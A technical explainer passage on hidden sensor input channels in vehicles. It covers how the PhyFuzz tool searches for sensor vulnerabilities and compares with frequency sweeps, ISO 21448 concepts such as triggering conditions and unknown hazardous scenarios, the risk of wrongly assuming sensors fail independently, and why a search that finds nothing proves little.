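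PhyFuzz first records the sensor's normal output for a long period and notes the range of several features, such as the average and the variation. If a sensor's average reading normally lies between 100 and 104 and a test signal raises it to 117, the reading is 13 above the range, or just over three times the range's width. The tool combines such measurements into a profile of the sensor's reaction. When a signal produces a new profile, the tool keeps that signal as a starting point for further tests. It gives a reaction's novelty four times as much weight as its size, so that it doesn't keep finding the same flaw. At the end, it repeats the suspicious tests to rule out background noise.

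Zheng and colleagues tested 13 sensors of nine types and report 46 vulnerabilities, six of them previously undisclosed. They seem to count each combination of signal and mechanism separately, so one sensor can have several. For four sensors, they also compared the tool with a sweep, the usual method of stepping through frequencies at even intervals, using roughly the same number of tests for each.

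| Sensor | Disturbances found by sweep | Disturbances found by PhyFuzz | Tests needed to find the most types of flaw (sweep / PhyFuzz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 935 | 1,249 | 2,802 / 37 |
| Accelerometer | 447 | 452 | 2,098 / 100 |
| Gyroscope | 75 | 144 | 800 / 300 |
| Pressure sensor | 85 | 645 | 1,700 / 172 |

Zheng and colleagues say PhyFuzz finds the most types of flaw 27 times faster on average. Much of that average comes from the microphone, where the tool was 76 times faster. With the gyroscope, it was less than three times faster. For the accelerometer, the total number of disturbances hardly differed, so the main advantage was finding different kinds of flaw early.

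PhyFuzz tested two cameras with sound and radio waves but did not use the laser on any light-measuring sensor. It therefore did not test for flicker or near-infrared effects, the hidden channels that matter most for vehicle cameras. It also excluded lidar and other sensors that send out their own signals. It did not compare the test signals with the thresholds of human perception, and some of its sounds are audible, so not every flaw it found is a hidden input channel.

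Searching for hidden channels is slow even with simple sensors. A radio test of one sensor took 12 to 14 hours, and cameras need more time per test because their output is more complex. *ConTest* (2025) describes a fuzzing tool for software-controlled machines and calls the range of possible inputs "prohibitively large". The tool uses a mathematical model of how the machine should behave to choose which inputs to try next.

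### Unknown hazardous scenarios

The car industry's standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but its design cannot handle a particular situation. The standard's term for the weakness is "functional insufficiency", and its term for the circumstance that exposes it is "triggering condition". If the LED sign showed a speed limit instead of free parking spaces, camera A's short exposure would be a functional insufficiency and the sign's pulsing would be a triggering condition. Deliberate attacks fall under separate cybersecurity standards.

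ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The standard's 2021 draft calls the unknown, hazardous ones Area 3. Most hidden channels start there, because nobody has perceived the signal or connected it with an error. Once engineers learn from a test that camera A misses pulsed signs, the situation becomes a known hazard, and they can change the camera or limit where the system operates.

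Testing usually starts from a description of where the vehicle will drive. Engineers then identify triggering conditions, build scenarios around them and derive specific tests, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) explains. Conditions that nobody has noticed are difficult to identify. The ISO 21448 standard lists factors in a scene, but *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes the list as a starting point. In November 2025, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* still found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically. If a team's list includes "road sign at dusk" but not the sign's pulse rate, the team may test a steady sign and miss the problem that the pulsing causes.

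The standard requires companies to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) meets criteria they set beforehand, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). They do not have to prove that Area 3 is empty. They can set a lower testing target for hazards that require two different sensors to fail, but only "subject to independence considerations", according to the standard's text as quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025).

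Whether sensors fail independently is crucial for hidden channels. If two sensors each miss one sign in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both miss the same sign once in a million. If the same pulsing light causes both failures, both can miss the same sign once in 1,000. A company that wrongly assumes independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

### When a search finds nothing

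Suppose engineers test 1,000 of the 10 billion flicker combinations, chosen at random, and find no failure. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or 30 million, could still cause a failure. The calculation also treats all combinations as equally important, although real lamps cluster around certain frequencies and an attacker would look for the combinations that fail.

Some channels are so narrow that a search at evenly spaced values can miss them. In Sumner's calculation, changing a lamp's frequency from 150 to 151 Hz can turn a persistent gap in a recording into one that hardly matters. Other channels appear only when two conditions coincide. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a scratched lens can produce normal pictures until a bright, compact light shines on the scratch and creates a streak, so an inspection without such a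 light would find nothing wrong.

A test may also miss a channel because its signal is too weak. PhyFuzz found no significant effect of radio waves on one of its two cameras, but its transmitter had no amplifier, and a stronger signal might still disturb that camera.

Closed camera processors make negative results harder to interpret. If a test signal leaves no trace in the output, an outsider can't tell whether a filter blocked it or software removed it in that scene. A filter would probably block the signal in other scenes too, but software might not remove it. An update could also change the processing, so engineers would need to repeat tests the camera had passed.

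Because testing cannot cover everything, ISO 21448 also requires companies to monitor their systems after release. Monitoring can catch problems that cause hard braking or make a driver intervene, but a missed sign may cause neither.
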